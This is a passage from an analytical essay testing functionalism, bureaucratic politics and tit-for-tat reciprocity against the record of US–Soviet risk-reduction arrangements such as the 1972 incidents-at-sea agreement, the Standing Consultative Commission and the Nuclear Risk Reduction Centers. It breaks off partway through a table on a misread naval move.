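Mitrany claimed that technical cooperation can continue while governments quarrel and, separately, that it spreads. He expected agencies to discover that their tasks overlapped and to coordinate, and people to get used to relying on them. He thought that enough of these agencies would "make frontiers meaningless", as Rosenboim quotes him, and eventually leave governments with little worth fighting over.

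Decent evidence from outside the military field supports the insulation claim. The Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, outlasted both world wars. In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed that the World Health Organization eradicate smallpox. An American doctor, Donald Henderson, later ran the campaign with large supplies of Soviet vaccine, and it continued through the Vietnam War and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia until the last natural case in 1977. However, both examples involve organisations with many members. Neither superpower could punish the other by stopping the work without also harming dozens of other countries, and that protection did not depend on how technical the work was.

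But cooperation should become less insulated from politics as it spreads. A body that only handles international mail is protected by its obscurity and gives an angry government little to use as leverage. If it also takes on trade, broadcasting and migration, it loses that obscurity, and governments will want control over it because they have strong and opposed views on those matters.

Expecting cooperation to spread can also make technical work political from the first day. Many American supporters of the 1958 exchange agreement hoped that contact with the West would loosen the Soviet system. Soviet officials understood this and closely controlled who could travel. Both governments roughly shared Mitrany's belief that cooperation spreads, so a chemist's research visit was a political matter before it began.

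A functionalist can answer that cooperation may spread to neighbouring tasks that are just as narrow. The naval agreement spread in this way. A 1973 protocol extended some of its protection to merchant ships, Britain signed a similar agreement with the Soviet Union in 1986, and in 1989 Washington and Moscow agreed on rules for their forces on land and in the air. None of these steps brought the navies into political disputes, but they also did little to end the Cold War, as Mitrany's larger hopes would require. The two governments signed the protocol at the height of détente, and the later agreements came after Mikhail Gorbachev took office and relations began to improve. Better political relations seem to have allowed the technical work to spread, whereas Mitrany expected mainly that technical work would improve political relations.

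### Haas: the technical is already political

Ernst Haas, an American political scientist, made the best-known attempt to repair the theory. He had studied the European Coal and Steel Community, in which six governments placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority in 1952. He used "spillover" to describe how cooperation in one sector created pressure for cooperation in the next. For example, a common market in coal works poorly if railways charge more to carry foreign coal, so the authority soon had to deal with freight rates.

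In *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964), Haas studied the International Labour Organization, which sets standards for working conditions and so seems like the kind of welfare body Mitrany had in mind. Each member country sends delegates from government, employers and workers. After the Soviet Union rejoined in 1954, Western employers objected that the manager of a state factory was not an employer. The question of who could serve as an employer delegate became a dispute about whether communist countries had any economic life independent of the state.

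Haas concluded that nobody can cleanly separate power from welfare, or technical questions from political ones. Governments decide for political reasons which tasks to treat as technical, how much money to give them and when to take them back. Experts are influenced by their employers, careers and convictions. On his account, a subject is technical only as long as the people with power are content to leave it to specialists. The later history of the International Labour Organization, which Haas studied, supports his view. The United States left it in 1977, complaining among other things that it had become too political, and returned in 1980.

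Haas kept the idea of spillover but changed the mechanism. Mitrany thought cooperation grows because needs overlap and people learn to value the common good. For Haas, it grows because officials, unions, companies and parties each see some advantage in extending it, often for different reasons, and because early decisions have unintended consequences. The head of an international organisation can help by choosing programmes that enough of these groups will support. People apply a lesson from one field to another only if they see an interest in doing so. Spillover is therefore not automatic, and it can stop or reverse if interests change.

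Haggard and Simmons give an example from trade that fits this version well. By the 1960s governments had negotiated away most of the tariffs that mattered, which exposed the other barriers they used to protect their industries. They then held a further round of talks on those barriers. Cooperation spread because its success had uncovered a practical problem, and no one had to develop any loyalty to an international body.

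Philippe Schmitter, a former student of Haas, added in 1970 that spillover was only one of several ways participants might respond to a crisis. They might also "encapsulate" their cooperation, making small adjustments without changing its scope. The pared-down naval review of May 1980 fits this description fairly well. Encapsulation is about the best outcome available for a risk-reduction arrangement when relations are bad, but accepting this means giving up the hope that technical cooperation will gradually reform the whole relationship.

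Haas's criticism makes insulation harder to explain. If a task is technical only while politicians leave it alone, then saying that an arrangement survived because it was technical comes close to saying that it survived because politicians left it alone. To avoid this circularity, functionalists need an independent way to predict which tasks politicians will leave alone, and Haas did not supply a general one. By 1975 he was calling his own field's theory of regional integration obsolete.

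### Experts who carry ideas

Later scholars dropped the claim that experts stand apart from politics and studied how experts influence it. They called a network of experts an "epistemic community" if its members were recognised as authorities on some part of the world and shared beliefs about how it works and what would improve it. The definition in Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* also requires common standards for judging evidence and a common policy project. This last requirement departs from Mitrany, who expected specialists to carry out a task without promoting a cause.

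Adler's case is the American arms-control community, and his account has four stages.

The ideas came first, in the 1950s, at places such as the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, and at universities where many scientists had worked in weapons laboratories during the war. Albert Wohlstetter's studies at RAND showed how vulnerable American bombers were on the ground. Economists such as Thomas Schelling brought in game theory and argued that two enemies could both gain from steps that made a surprise attack less tempting. These people disagreed about a good deal, and Adler describes them as several factions with common ground against rivals, including strategists who thought a nuclear war could be fought and won. He takes this as evidence that such a community can have influence without being very coherent.

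The American government then chose among the ideas. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, President Dwight Eisenhower brought a group of scientists into the White House as his Science Advisory Committee. One of them, Jerome Wiesner, had been staff director of an official civil defence study, which convinced him that no defence could really protect the population in a global nuclear war. He became President John Kennedy's science adviser in 1961. Most senior military officers found the new theories odd because the theories seemed to imply that American forces should perhaps not even aim at Soviet forces.

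Arms-control ideas spread more slowly to the Soviet side. At a 1958 conference of experts in Geneva on detecting nuclear tests, the Western scientists often said they expected to persuade their Eastern counterparts by logical argument. Scientists also met privately at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957. Yet as late as 1967, when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Premier Kosygin that missile defences would speed up the arms race, Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and offence immoral.

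Five years later the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which wrote the idea into law and set up a commission where officials could keep discussing it. Adler calls this last stage retention. Because the idea has become part of an institution, governments keep it after the people who thought of it leave office.

His account is stronger on the American side than on the Soviet side. It is hard to dispute that American experts supplied the basis for Washington's negotiating position, but it is less clear whether Soviet leaders signed because they had accepted the theory. They also faced a rival with better electronics that had started to build its own missile defence, and a government that expects to lose a race has good reason to call it off. The political scientist Steve Weber offered another explanation, that nuclear weapons had changed the structure of world politics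 and made the two superpowers joint custodians of the system. Both explanations account for the treaty without ideas spreading from the United States to the Soviet Union, but neither explains very well why Soviet officials ended up using American concepts to describe what they were doing.

The evidence on whether experts' work is insulated from politics is mixed. Their ties can last when official ones fail. The US National Academy of Sciences formed a committee on arms control in 1980, and its members met regularly with Soviet scientists from 1981, through the worst years of the decade. But in February 1980 the same academy had suspended its joint seminars with the Soviet academy because Moscow had sent the physicist Andrei Sakharov into internal exile. Washington did not force the scientists to do this; they acted on their own political view about the treatment of a colleague, as Haas would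 have expected.

The 1972 treaty also shows that expert cooperation can become a political target when it spreads to the centre of politics. The expert community's ideas came to govern one of the most important weapons decisions either country faced, which gave everyone who disagreed with those ideas a reason to attack the treaty. The United States withdrew in 2002, under a president allied with the critics.

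### Ding: harder technology needs more trust

If being technical insulates work from politics, more technical work should be at least as well insulated. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers evidence on this in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), which examines when the United States has managed to share nuclear safety and security technology with rivals. He compared American dealings with the Soviet Union, later Russia, and with China, including failed attempts. As Hatz (2025) summarises it in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Ding found that success depends on how complex the technology is and how much the two sides trust each other. Complex technologies require close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

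The electronic locks on American nuclear weapons show why sharing an idea is easier than helping another country apply it. The basic idea is that a weapon will not work until someone enters a code. A Pentagon official, John McNaughton, could describe this in a public speech in December 1962, and Soviet engineers could use it to design their own lock without meeting an American. Helping another country fit an advanced lock inside a particular warhead is much harder. The engineers would have to discuss how the warhead works, and the country receiving help would wonder whether its rival had learned how to disable the warhead. Much of the skill is also tacit, meaning that specialists learn it by working together and cannot fully write it down.

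Washington and Moscow began close cooperation of this kind only around the end of the Cold War. The directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories exchanged visits in early 1992, and in December 1994 the two governments agreed to exchange information on the safety and security of warheads. American laboratories started a smaller programme with their Chinese counterparts in the mid-1990s. That programme ended within a few years, amid an uproar in Washington over alleged Chinese nuclear spying.

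So the most demanding technical work needed the best political relations, roughly the opposite of what Mitrany would predict. The evidence covers only a handful of cases, and the United States was the more advanced partner in all of them. Trust between specialists also rose and fell with relations between their governments, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. But judging by the order of events, politics seems to have mattered more. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos who took part in both programmes, writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that scientific cooperation with China followed the political opening of the early 1970s, and that nuclear cooperation came soon after.

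Later US cooperation with China on nuclear security, which means keeping nuclear material away from thieves and terrorists, fits a functionalist account for a time. The two countries jointly opened a training centre outside Beijing in 2016. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Pomper and Dalnoki-Veress, in *The Little Known Success Story of U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation*, still described it as a success that continued despite clashes over trade, the South China Sea and North Korea. By July 2026, NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, reported that strategic competition had derailed official engagement on the subject. NTI also warned that any diplomatic event between the two could turn into a contest, even one on an unrelated topic. Experts from the two countries still met at the centre that month, so contact between specialists outlasted the official programme,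 though without official backing they can only talk.

### The exchanges that governments cut

Functionalists have the most trouble explaining which US–Soviet ties broke. Washington cut many of the scientific exchanges, which were among the most technical links between the two countries. Yet the naval agreement survived, even though it belonged to armed services that were preparing to fight each other.

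The comparison is unusually fair because the two governments signed the naval agreement and four agreements on scientific cooperation in the same week, at the Moscow summit of May 1972.

| Agreement signed in May 1972 | Kind of work | What happened in the early 1980s |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents at sea | Rules and signals for warships and aircraft; yearly review | Yearly reviews continued until the missed meeting of spring 1985 |
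| Science and technology | Joint research in many fields | Washington let it lapse in 1982 |
| Space | Joint missions and research; led to the Apollo–Soyuz docking of 1975 | Washington let it lapse in 1982 |
| Medical science and public health | Research on heart disease, cancer and other illnesses | In force, with less activity |
| Environmental protection | Research on pollution and conservation | In force, with less activity |

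All five arrangements came out of détente and faced the invasion of Afghanistan and the crisis in Poland. How technical they were does not predict which ones survived. Docking two spacecraft takes more engineering than agreeing not to shine a searchlight at a ship's bridge, but the naval agreement survived and the space agreement lapsed.

Functionalists can reasonably reply that Mitrany's theory is about tasks that both sides need done, and that technical content alone does not make a task necessary. Research visits and joint missions were sometimes valuable, but governments had set up many of them partly to advertise better relations, and that purpose disappeared when relations soured. The navies still needed to prevent collisions, because their ships continued to meet every week after the invasion of Afghanistan. If the two navies had stopped talking, they would have felt the effects within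 months, whereas a cancelled joint research project might go unmissed for years.

This reply improves the theory by supplying the independent sign that Haas left out. One can ask in advance what would go wrong, and how soon, if the work stopped. The hotline and the naval agreement rank high by that measure and most of the exchanges rank low, which largely matches how they fared. The measure also fits what happened after the KAL 007 shootdown. Reagan refused to renew a general agreement on cooperation in transport, but in 1985 the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan agreed to link their air traffic controllers in the North Pacific. The link met a specific need that the shootdown had exposed, which was to keep another straying airliner from being shot down.

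The measure works less well among the scientific agreements. Stopping the work on pollution would have done no quick harm, yet that agreement outlived the one on space. A better guide is what political scientists call relative gains, meaning what one side gets from cooperation compared with its rival. American officials suspected that Soviet institutes were getting valuable technology out of the broader scientific programmes, so ending those looked like a way to hurt Moscow without doing much harm to the United States. Heart disease research offered far less technology worth taking. A collision at sea would harm both navies about equally, so abandoning the naval agreement would have hurt the American side as well. When governments use this political calculation to decide which technical ties to keep, those ties are not really separate from politics.

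The functionalist reply also moves a long way towards regime theory. If shared need protects an arrangement, then the explanation rests on the two sides' interests, as Keohane's does, and calling the arrangement "technical" adds little. Functionalists can still make a point about form. Because the task was narrow, the navies could keep the agreement small, leave diplomats mostly out of it and avoid any general statement about US–Soviet relations that a later president would want to disown, such as the 1973 pledge on preventing nuclear war.

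Even in this form, the theory does not fully explain the events of spring 1980. The Pentagon officials who considered postponing the naval review faced the same risk of collision as the officers who wanted to hold it. Shared need explains why the meeting was worth having, but some officials still had to make the case for going to Moscow, and Mitrany's theory does not explain who they would be or why they would win.

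## Bureaucratic politics: agencies that protect their own arrangements

Naval officers were the natural people to argue for the Moscow trip, because their service ran the agreement. Theorists of bureaucratic politics base their explanation on this kind of departmental interest. They see a government as a group of departments with their own budgets, habits and ambitions, rather than as a single person with one set of aims. One department can therefore go on working with an adversary while another organises a boycott.

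*Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) gave the approach its best-known form. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, thought that most writers on foreign affairs explained a government's action by finding a national goal that made it sensible. He proposed two alternatives to this "rational policy" model. Model II explains government action by organisational routines, and Model III by bargaining among officials.

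### Routines and bargains

In the routines model, most of what a government does is the output of large organisations following standard procedures. Governments need these procedures to coordinate hundreds of people and can't rewrite them in the middle of a crisis, so leaders choose among the routines that already exist. Allison's rule of thumb is that the best guide to what an organisation will do tomorrow is what it is doing today. He quotes President Franklin Roosevelt's complaint that changing anything in the Navy was like "punching a feather bed".

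Allison's main example is the naval blockade of Cuba in October 1962. President Kennedy wanted to give the Soviet leaders time to think, but the Navy already had its own detailed plan. When Defense Secretary McNamara went to the command room to ask how the Navy would stop the first ship, Admiral George Anderson waved the book of naval regulations at him and suggested that he go back to his office. Allison also inferred from ship positions that the Navy had probably not carried out Kennedy's order to move the blockade line closer to Cuba, though he admits this is partly speculative.

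The bargaining model is about the people at the top of these organisations, who share power and disagree. The resulting policy may be one that none of them intended. An official's post strongly influences his opinions, or in the phrase Allison made famous, "where you stand depends on where you sit". When Congress looked into the Air Force's new B-36 bomber in 1949, an admiral called it a bad gamble with national security and the Secretary of the Air Force praised it, as people would have expected from their posts.

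Each model explains differently why arrangements are insulated from political hostility. Once two governments have set up a risk-reduction arrangement, it becomes a routine of calendar dates, message forms and duty rosters. The hotline's operators, for example, send each other test messages every hour. Such an arrangement continues without any further decision, but to end it someone has to notice it, draft an order, get other offices to agree and deal with the consequences. Allison adds that organisations tend to continue a programme well after its disadvantages outweigh its benefits.

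The bargaining model explains what happens when someone tries to cancel an arrangement. The agency that owns it benefits from it, for example through safer operations, staff, prestige or access to the other side, so its officials will defend the arrangement. They usually know more about it than the people who want to cancel it.

Let p be the chance that one government's leaders notice an arrangement during a crisis and consider stopping it, and q the chance that they then overrule its owner. Routine keeps p low, and a determined owner keeps q low. The arrangement survives on that government's side with probability 1 − pq. Either government can end it, so if the two decide independently, it survives the crisis with probability (1 − p₁q₁)(1 − p₂q₂).

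Suppose that p is 0.5 and q is 0.2 on both sides. The arrangement then has an 81 per cent chance of surviving one crisis and a 43 per cent chance of surviving four. If one side has no real owner and its q rises to 0.8, those chances fall to 54 per cent and about 9 per cent. The numbers are invented, and the two sides' decisions are not independent, because talk of cancelling in one capital may provoke the other. Even so, the example shows that a strong owner in Washington cannot make up for the lack of one in Moscow.

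### The navies

According to Winkler's paper for the Naval History and Heritage Command, when the American delegation landed in Moscow in October 1971, its Soviet hosts promised that it would avoid the usual obstructions because the navy was in charge. The US Navy wanted Soviet ships to stop aiming weapons at American carrier groups, firing flares and manoeuvring dangerously while aircraft were taking off or ships were taking on supplies.

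The US Navy also got an agreement on terms it liked, giving up very little that it valued. The Soviets wanted fixed minimum distances between ships, but American naval intelligence objected because Soviet agents could look over American warships during hundreds of port visits, while the Americans had to get close to Soviet ships at sea to learn much about them. The Soviets proposed minimum distances again at later reviews, and the Americans always refused.

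Admirals could now settle incidents among themselves, which probably helped too. After two collisions in the Sea of Japan in 1967, Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, had suggested considering whether to let American ships open fire when Soviet ships challenged them this way.

Either government could have ended the Navy's agreement on six months' notice. Otherwise it renewed automatically every three years, and nobody had to sign anything or defend it in public. Two of the renewals fell in May 1981 and May 1984, when relations were very bad. The science and space agreements needed a decision to continue, so Washington could end them in 1982 by doing nothing. The environmental agreement renewed automatically, like the Navy's, and survived. Allison's routines model explains this difference better than the technical content of the work does.

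### The Standing Consultative Commission

The commission that dealt with compliance under the 1972 arms agreements belonged to a weaker agency. According to *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)*, a declassified American background paper, both sides had seen that a permanent joint body would probably be useful, and they formally created the commission in a memorandum of 21 December 1972. The memorandum also made it responsible for the 1971 accord on accidental war. The commissioners met privately in Geneva, usually at least twice a year. They could discuss suspected violations, interference with the means each side used to monitor the other, and amendments to the agreements, according to *SCC*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

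No single agency controlled the American half of the commission. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 243* (1986) called for a commissioner chosen by the president, a deputy, and a representative from each participating agency. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a small body that Congress had created in 1961, organised their support. The agency had the most to gain from the commission, which gave it regular dealings with Moscow and a part in interpreting the treaties. But it had no ships or missiles, and far larger departments had a say in what the commissioner could tell the Soviets.

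The White House also watched the commission closely. In *SCC NSDM*, Lodal and Sonnenfeld (1974) wrote to Henry Kissinger, then both Secretary of State and national security adviser, about a directive that required White House clearance for every substantive statement on the commission's activities and stressed the need to prevent leaks. In September 1979 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee heard the current and former American commissioners, Robert Buchheim and Sidney Graybeal, in closed session. Secrecy suited the talks, but it left the commission with few outside supporters when it needed them.

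Because the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required the commission to exist, a president would have found it much easier to make the commission useless than to close it. He could do so by sending a commissioner to Geneva with nothing to say.

### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The risk reduction centres grew out of a more ambitious plan. In the early 1980s Senator Sam Nunn and Senator John Warner, who had led the American side in the naval negotiations, began pressing for centres that would help the superpowers manage a nuclear crisis. The Reagan administration accepted a much smaller version. One of its two chief negotiators was Richard Perle, a Pentagon official known for his hostility to arms control. The 1987 agreement limited the centres to exchanging notifications and left urgent messages between leaders to the hotline.

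State Department watch officers run the American centre day and night, and the Ministry of Defence runs the one in Moscow. Most of their messages are dull and follow a fixed format. For example, one side might notify the other that it has moved a missile launcher to a repair depot or that an inspection team will arrive on a certain date. Under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notifications between February 2011 and February 2023, or nearly six a day. The staffs also have to meet at least once a year to discuss how the system is working.

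Each centre benefited the agency that ran it. The State Department got a permanent operation whose workload grew as new agreements, including some with other countries, named the centre as their channel. The Soviet Ministry of Defence kept control of messages about its own missiles. Leaders on either side could have closed their centre, but they would then have needed another way to send every message that these agreements required.

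President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, and most Russian notifications under the treaty stopped. Washington withheld its own from June. Both sides kept announcing launches of long-range ballistic missiles under the 1988 agreement, so the centres still had work to do when New START expired in February 2026. Daily message traffic had not protected the treaty notifications once a president took a personal interest in them. It may have helped the centres survive, because they handled messages for several agreements and could lose the largest and remain useful.

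### The Soviet side

The theory is hardest to test on the Soviet side. Allison admits that even American documents tend to obscure bargaining, so an analyst needs to interview many of the participants before their memories fade. Historians of the Soviet Navy have rarely been able to do that. Winkler mostly infers Soviet admirals' aims from their actions and from what American officers remembered hearing.

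One such memory comes from Captain Robert Congdon, a member of the American delegation in 1971. At a reception in Leningrad he tried to talk to a young Soviet commander whose hands were shaking. A senior Soviet captain took Congdon aside and explained that the fleet had grown very fast, that the navy had put young officers trained on the new weapons in command of its ships, and that their seniors worried about their maturity and shiphandling. Congdon was paraphrasing the conversation two decades later, but if his account is accurate, the Soviet naval command wanted rules partly to control its own captains.

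Winkler suggests that prestige was another motive. The navy had long ranked low among the Soviet armed services, and it was now the only one with a direct relationship with its American counterpart. In a paper for the same 1996 colloquium, Mary Glantz counted 37 articles on purely naval topics in *Voennaia mysl'*, the Soviet General Staff's restricted journal, between 1972 and about 1980, compared with 33 in the previous fourteen years. Interest fell sharply in the first half of the 1980s. This fits the prestige theory fairly well, since an admiral losing influence at home has more reason to keep his American connection, though he may also be less able to defend it.

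Historians disagree about why Moscow agreed to talk. It accepted the American proposal on 10 November 1970, the day after a Soviet destroyer collided with the British aircraft carrier *Ark Royal*. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum's *What Prevented WWIII?* (2018) links the two events. Winkler doubts the link, arguing much as Allison would that no bureaucracy reacts that quickly. He takes more seriously a guess by the American chargé d'affaires in Moscow that the Soviet government wanted to make a friendly military gesture to make up for having just held two American generals whose plane had strayed into Soviet Armenia. If so, the foreign ministry's needs mattered at least as much as the navy's.

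There is better evidence that Soviet agencies guarded their areas of authority. By American accounts, a Soviet general at the 1969 arms talks asked the Americans not to discuss details of Soviet weapons in front of Soviet civilians, who were not supposed to know them. So the Soviet military treated information as its own property. But it is only a plausible guess that Soviet admirals ever had to defend the naval agreement in Moscow, let alone that they won.

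### Who overrules whom

Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, attacked the whole approach, arguing that presidents have much more power over agencies than Allison allows. They choose the department heads, decide who gets a hearing, influence budgets and can dismiss anyone who disagrees too much. Officials also do not always take the position their department's interests would suggest. In the missile crisis, Defense Secretary McNamara was far less keen on force than the officers under him, and in 1966 and 1967 he favoured diplomacy in Vietnam while the Secretary of State took the military's side.

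Krasner also thought the theory was bad for democracy. If the bureaucracy decides policy, voters cannot sensibly punish a president for what the government does. The same worry applies to an agency that quietly maintains contacts with an adversary against the wishes of elected officials.

The record of the arrangements gives him a good deal of support. Weinberger owed his job to Reagan, and in 1985 he overruled the Navy on its own agreement. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency is an even better example, because a president has little need to overrule an owner agency after putting a sceptic in charge of it. From 1983 its director was Kenneth Adelman, who was sceptical of formal arms treaties.

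In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) make the more theoretical criticism that the models are too loose to yield firm predictions. Simple routines often produce complex behaviour, contrary to Allison's assumption. Chess has only a few kinds of piece, each with simple moves, yet nobody could ever play through all the possible games. An organisation with many rules is also hard to predict because two rules may apply to the same situation. For example, a defence ministry may routinely meet the Soviet Navy every year and also routinely suspend military contacts after an outrage. The routines model does not predict which routine the ministry will follow.

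Bendor and Hammond call the bargaining model "an analytical kitchen sink" because it includes personalities, posts, skill, friendships and much else without explaining how these combine. They also ask why a president would bargain with people he can dismiss, and answer that he may have to when subordinates have allies in Congress and he lacks enough support of his own. Subordinates who know more than he does also have influence, but Bendor and Hammond expect them to use it more subtly than by bargaining, for instance through the advice they give him or how they carry out his orders.

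Bendor and Hammond do give the theory some support. Citing James March and Herbert Simon, they point out that an individual can attend to only one thing at a time, while an organisation can attend to as many things as it has offices. This helps explain how a government's separate policies could be insulated from its president's fury about Afghanistan.

Their main criticism still applies to any analyst who looks for the owner after the event. If the theory is confirmed whether an agency defends an arrangement or attacks it, the theory predicts nothing. An analyst has to work out beforehand which agencies gain from an arrangement, which lose and which have the power to block it.

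### When agencies obstruct

Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, describes the Standing Consultative Commission as particularly active under Carter and heavily downplayed during Reagan's first term. Pentagon officials who wanted to be free of the SALT limits had little use for a body that might settle accusations of Soviet cheating, because those accusations were among their best arguments. The Soviet Union also gave them grounds for complaint by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. The commission never resolved that issue satisfactorily.

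The SCC Backstopping Committee's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985) provides one example of the result. The committee brought several agencies together in Washington to prepare the commissioner's instructions. On 28 September 1985, eleven days before the next session, a memorandum to the White House listed issues that still needed a decision. According to a covering note, an earlier delay had done no harm because the executive branch had been "incapable" of dealing with the matter that week.

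Reagan announced in May 1986 that he would stop observing the SALT II limits, and Moscow asked for a special session. That July, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Aides Back SALT Meeting* reported that most of his arms control advisers wanted to accept, despite Pentagon objections. The advisers disagreed about whether to put the American charges of Soviet violations on the agenda in advance. By December, an opinion article, the Los Angeles Times' *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*, claimed that opponents of SALT within the administration had "essentially destroyed" the commission.

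That was too strong, since the commission lasted until 2002, and in June 1985 its members still managed to agree on how the 1971 accord applied to nuclear terrorism. But the two models differ here. Routine kept the meetings going, and the session of October 1985 was the twenty-ninth. Bargaining among hostile agencies left the delegates with little to offer one another on the issues that mattered most. The regular meetings therefore made the commission look better insulated than it was.

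Obstruction therefore counts against any general claim that agencies protect cooperation. It counts less strongly against the narrower claim that an agency protects an arrangement it benefits from and controls. The Navy both benefited and had control. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency benefited from the commission but had to share control with departments that would have been happy to see it fail.

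### What leaders notice

Defenders of the theory can accept Krasner's point about presidential power and reply that presidents use that power only on issues they notice. Krasner himself says that agencies can make their own policy when the president is neither interested nor paying attention. Bendor and Hammond cite a study by Wilfrid Kohl, who compared several models of foreign policy-making and found that bureaucratic politics flourished mostly when the president and his aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear preferences.

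This helps explain which part of the naval agreement ran into trouble in 1985. Weinberger objected to the social side of the visit, but he did not tell American captains to ignore the rules at sea. Most politicians don't know which signal flags a destroyer flies and have little interest in changing them.

A weakness of this reply is that leaders are most likely to notice an obscure arrangement when hostility is high, because they are then looking for things to cancel. Obscurity is therefore poor protection in the worst crises, when the arrangement's survival depends on how hard the agency that owns it can defend it.

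The hotline is an exception, because presidents have always known about it. The leaders who could have closed it were also the people who used it. Allison suggests that an American president and a Soviet leader, who each lived with the daily responsibility for nuclear war, might understand each other's position better than their own colleagues did, and would therefore value a private way to talk.

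### What the theory predicts

An arrangement should be insulated from hostility when each government has an agency that runs it, gains directly from it and can defend it in high-level arguments. The two agencies need similar stakes and influence, but not necessarily the same profession. Diplomats run one risk reduction centre and soldiers run the other, which causes little trouble because the centres only pass on messages. Naval officers have to judge whether a manoeuvre was dangerous, so it helps that both sides know how to handle a ship. If one side leaves the work to a committee of rivals or an office with no influence, the arrangement should stall on that side, however keen the other is. For a US–China channel on AI, it would matter a good deal which agencies answered the messages.

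An agency will protect an arrangement only if the agency itself would miss the gains. Everyone shares a general benefit such as "better relations", so no department has much reason to fight for it, whereas a navy whose ships stop colliding has lower repair bills.

Frequent use should also help an arrangement survive, because it keeps staff assigned to it, gives the agency that runs it recent examples to cite and makes any interruption inconvenient. Routine use helps most, so a channel that carries several ordinary messages a day should be safer than one that depends on an annual ceremonial visit. An arrangement that nobody uses should last only until someone finds a reason to end it.

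## Tit-for-tat reciprocity: when punishment stays within one issue

An agency defending its arrangement can usually also argue that the other side will answer any breach in kind. Theorists of reciprocity think this expected response is enough to explain why each government keeps the rules. In their view, breaking the rules would bring a small gain now and a larger loss later, when the rival stops keeping them too. They count only the loss from the rival's response, whereas regime theorists also count the damage to a government's reputation. Reciprocity doesn't require either side to trust the other or to have an office with a stake in the arrangement.

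In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) describes how troops in facing trenches during the First World War often avoided doing each other much harm between large battles, provided the enemy did the same. A British officer who took over a quiet sector from the French learned that they fired two shots for every one that came over but never fired first. The generals wanted constant attrition, yet the restraint lasted for several years. It was about as well insulated from wider hostility as cooperation can be, since the two armies were at war. One likely reason is that soldiers retaliated for shots fired at their own stretch of trench but did not punish the men opposite for attacks elsewhere.

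### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Axelrod, an American political scientist, analysed such situations as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. It has four payoffs, shown here with the numbers he used:

- T, the temptation to defect while the other player cooperates: 5
- R, the reward for mutual cooperation: 3
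- P, the punishment for mutual defection: 1
- S, the sucker's payoff for cooperating while the other player defects: 0

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S and R is more than the average of T and S, so the players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

For two navies, cooperating might mean keeping a safe distance and defecting might mean harassing the other's ships. If the other navy holds back, a navy gets 5 points by harassing and 3 by holding back. If the other navy harasses, it gets 1 by harassing and 0 by holding back. Each navy does better by harassing in both cases, so both harass and get 1, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

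Repeating the game does not produce cooperation if both players know which round is the last. Neither can be punished after that round, so both defect in it. That leaves no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. This reasoning does not apply to rivals who expect to keep meeting with no known end. Axelrod gives each move a weight, w, between 0 and 1, relative to the move before it. A low w means that the players care little about the future or doubt that they will meet again.

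Tit-for-tat means cooperating on the first move and then copying the other player's last move. Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play one another, and a four-line tit-for-tat program from the psychologist Anatol Rapoport beat the other thirteen entries. Axelrod then published the results and ran a second tournament with 62 entries from six countries, which Rapoport's program also won. It had the highest average score because it drew other programs into cooperation, though it never outscored the opponent it was playing.

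Its success in a tournament depended on who else entered, so Axelrod also worked out when no strategy can do better against tit-for-tat than cooperating. Steady cooperation earns R on every move, for a total of R/(1 − w). Because tit-for-tat remembers only one move, he had to check just two ways of cheating. A player who always defects gets T once and P ever after, for a total of T + wP/(1 − w). A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating gets T and S in turn, for a total of (T + wS)/(1 − w²). Neither beats steady cooperation if w is at least as large as both of these fractions:

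- (T − R)/(T − P)
- (T − R)/(R − S)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 the fractions are 1/2 and 2/3, so tit-for-tat is stable when w is at least 2/3.

Both fractions have T − R on top, the extra gain from cheating a cooperative partner. The smaller that gain, the less the players need to care about the future for cooperation to last. Cooperation is harder to sustain when players expect the relationship to end soon. Axelrod quotes Julius Caesar's remark that Pompey's allies deserted him once they thought his prospects were hopeless. The superpowers, by contrast, could expect to keep dealing with each other year after year.

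Quick detection also helps because it brings the reply closer to the offence, which raises w. A captain knows within seconds that another ship has cut across his bow, while a government may need months to discover a forbidden missile. On this account, rules for ships at sea should be easier to enforce by reciprocity than limits on arsenals.

The theory is better at explaining how cooperation lasts than how it begins. Axelrod shows that constant defection is also stable, however much weight the players give to future payoffs, because a player facing someone who will never cooperate can only lose by trying. Two governments that start out hostile can therefore stay that way even if both would gain from cooperating.

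### What happens after a misread move

Suppose both navies play tit-for-tat and have cooperated twice. In their third encounter, an American destroyer makes a harmless turn, and the Soviet captain mistakes it for harassment. In the table, C stands for cooperation and D for defection.

| Encounter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy | C | C | C (misread as D) | C | D | C | D |
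| Soviet Navy | C | C | C | D | C | D | C |

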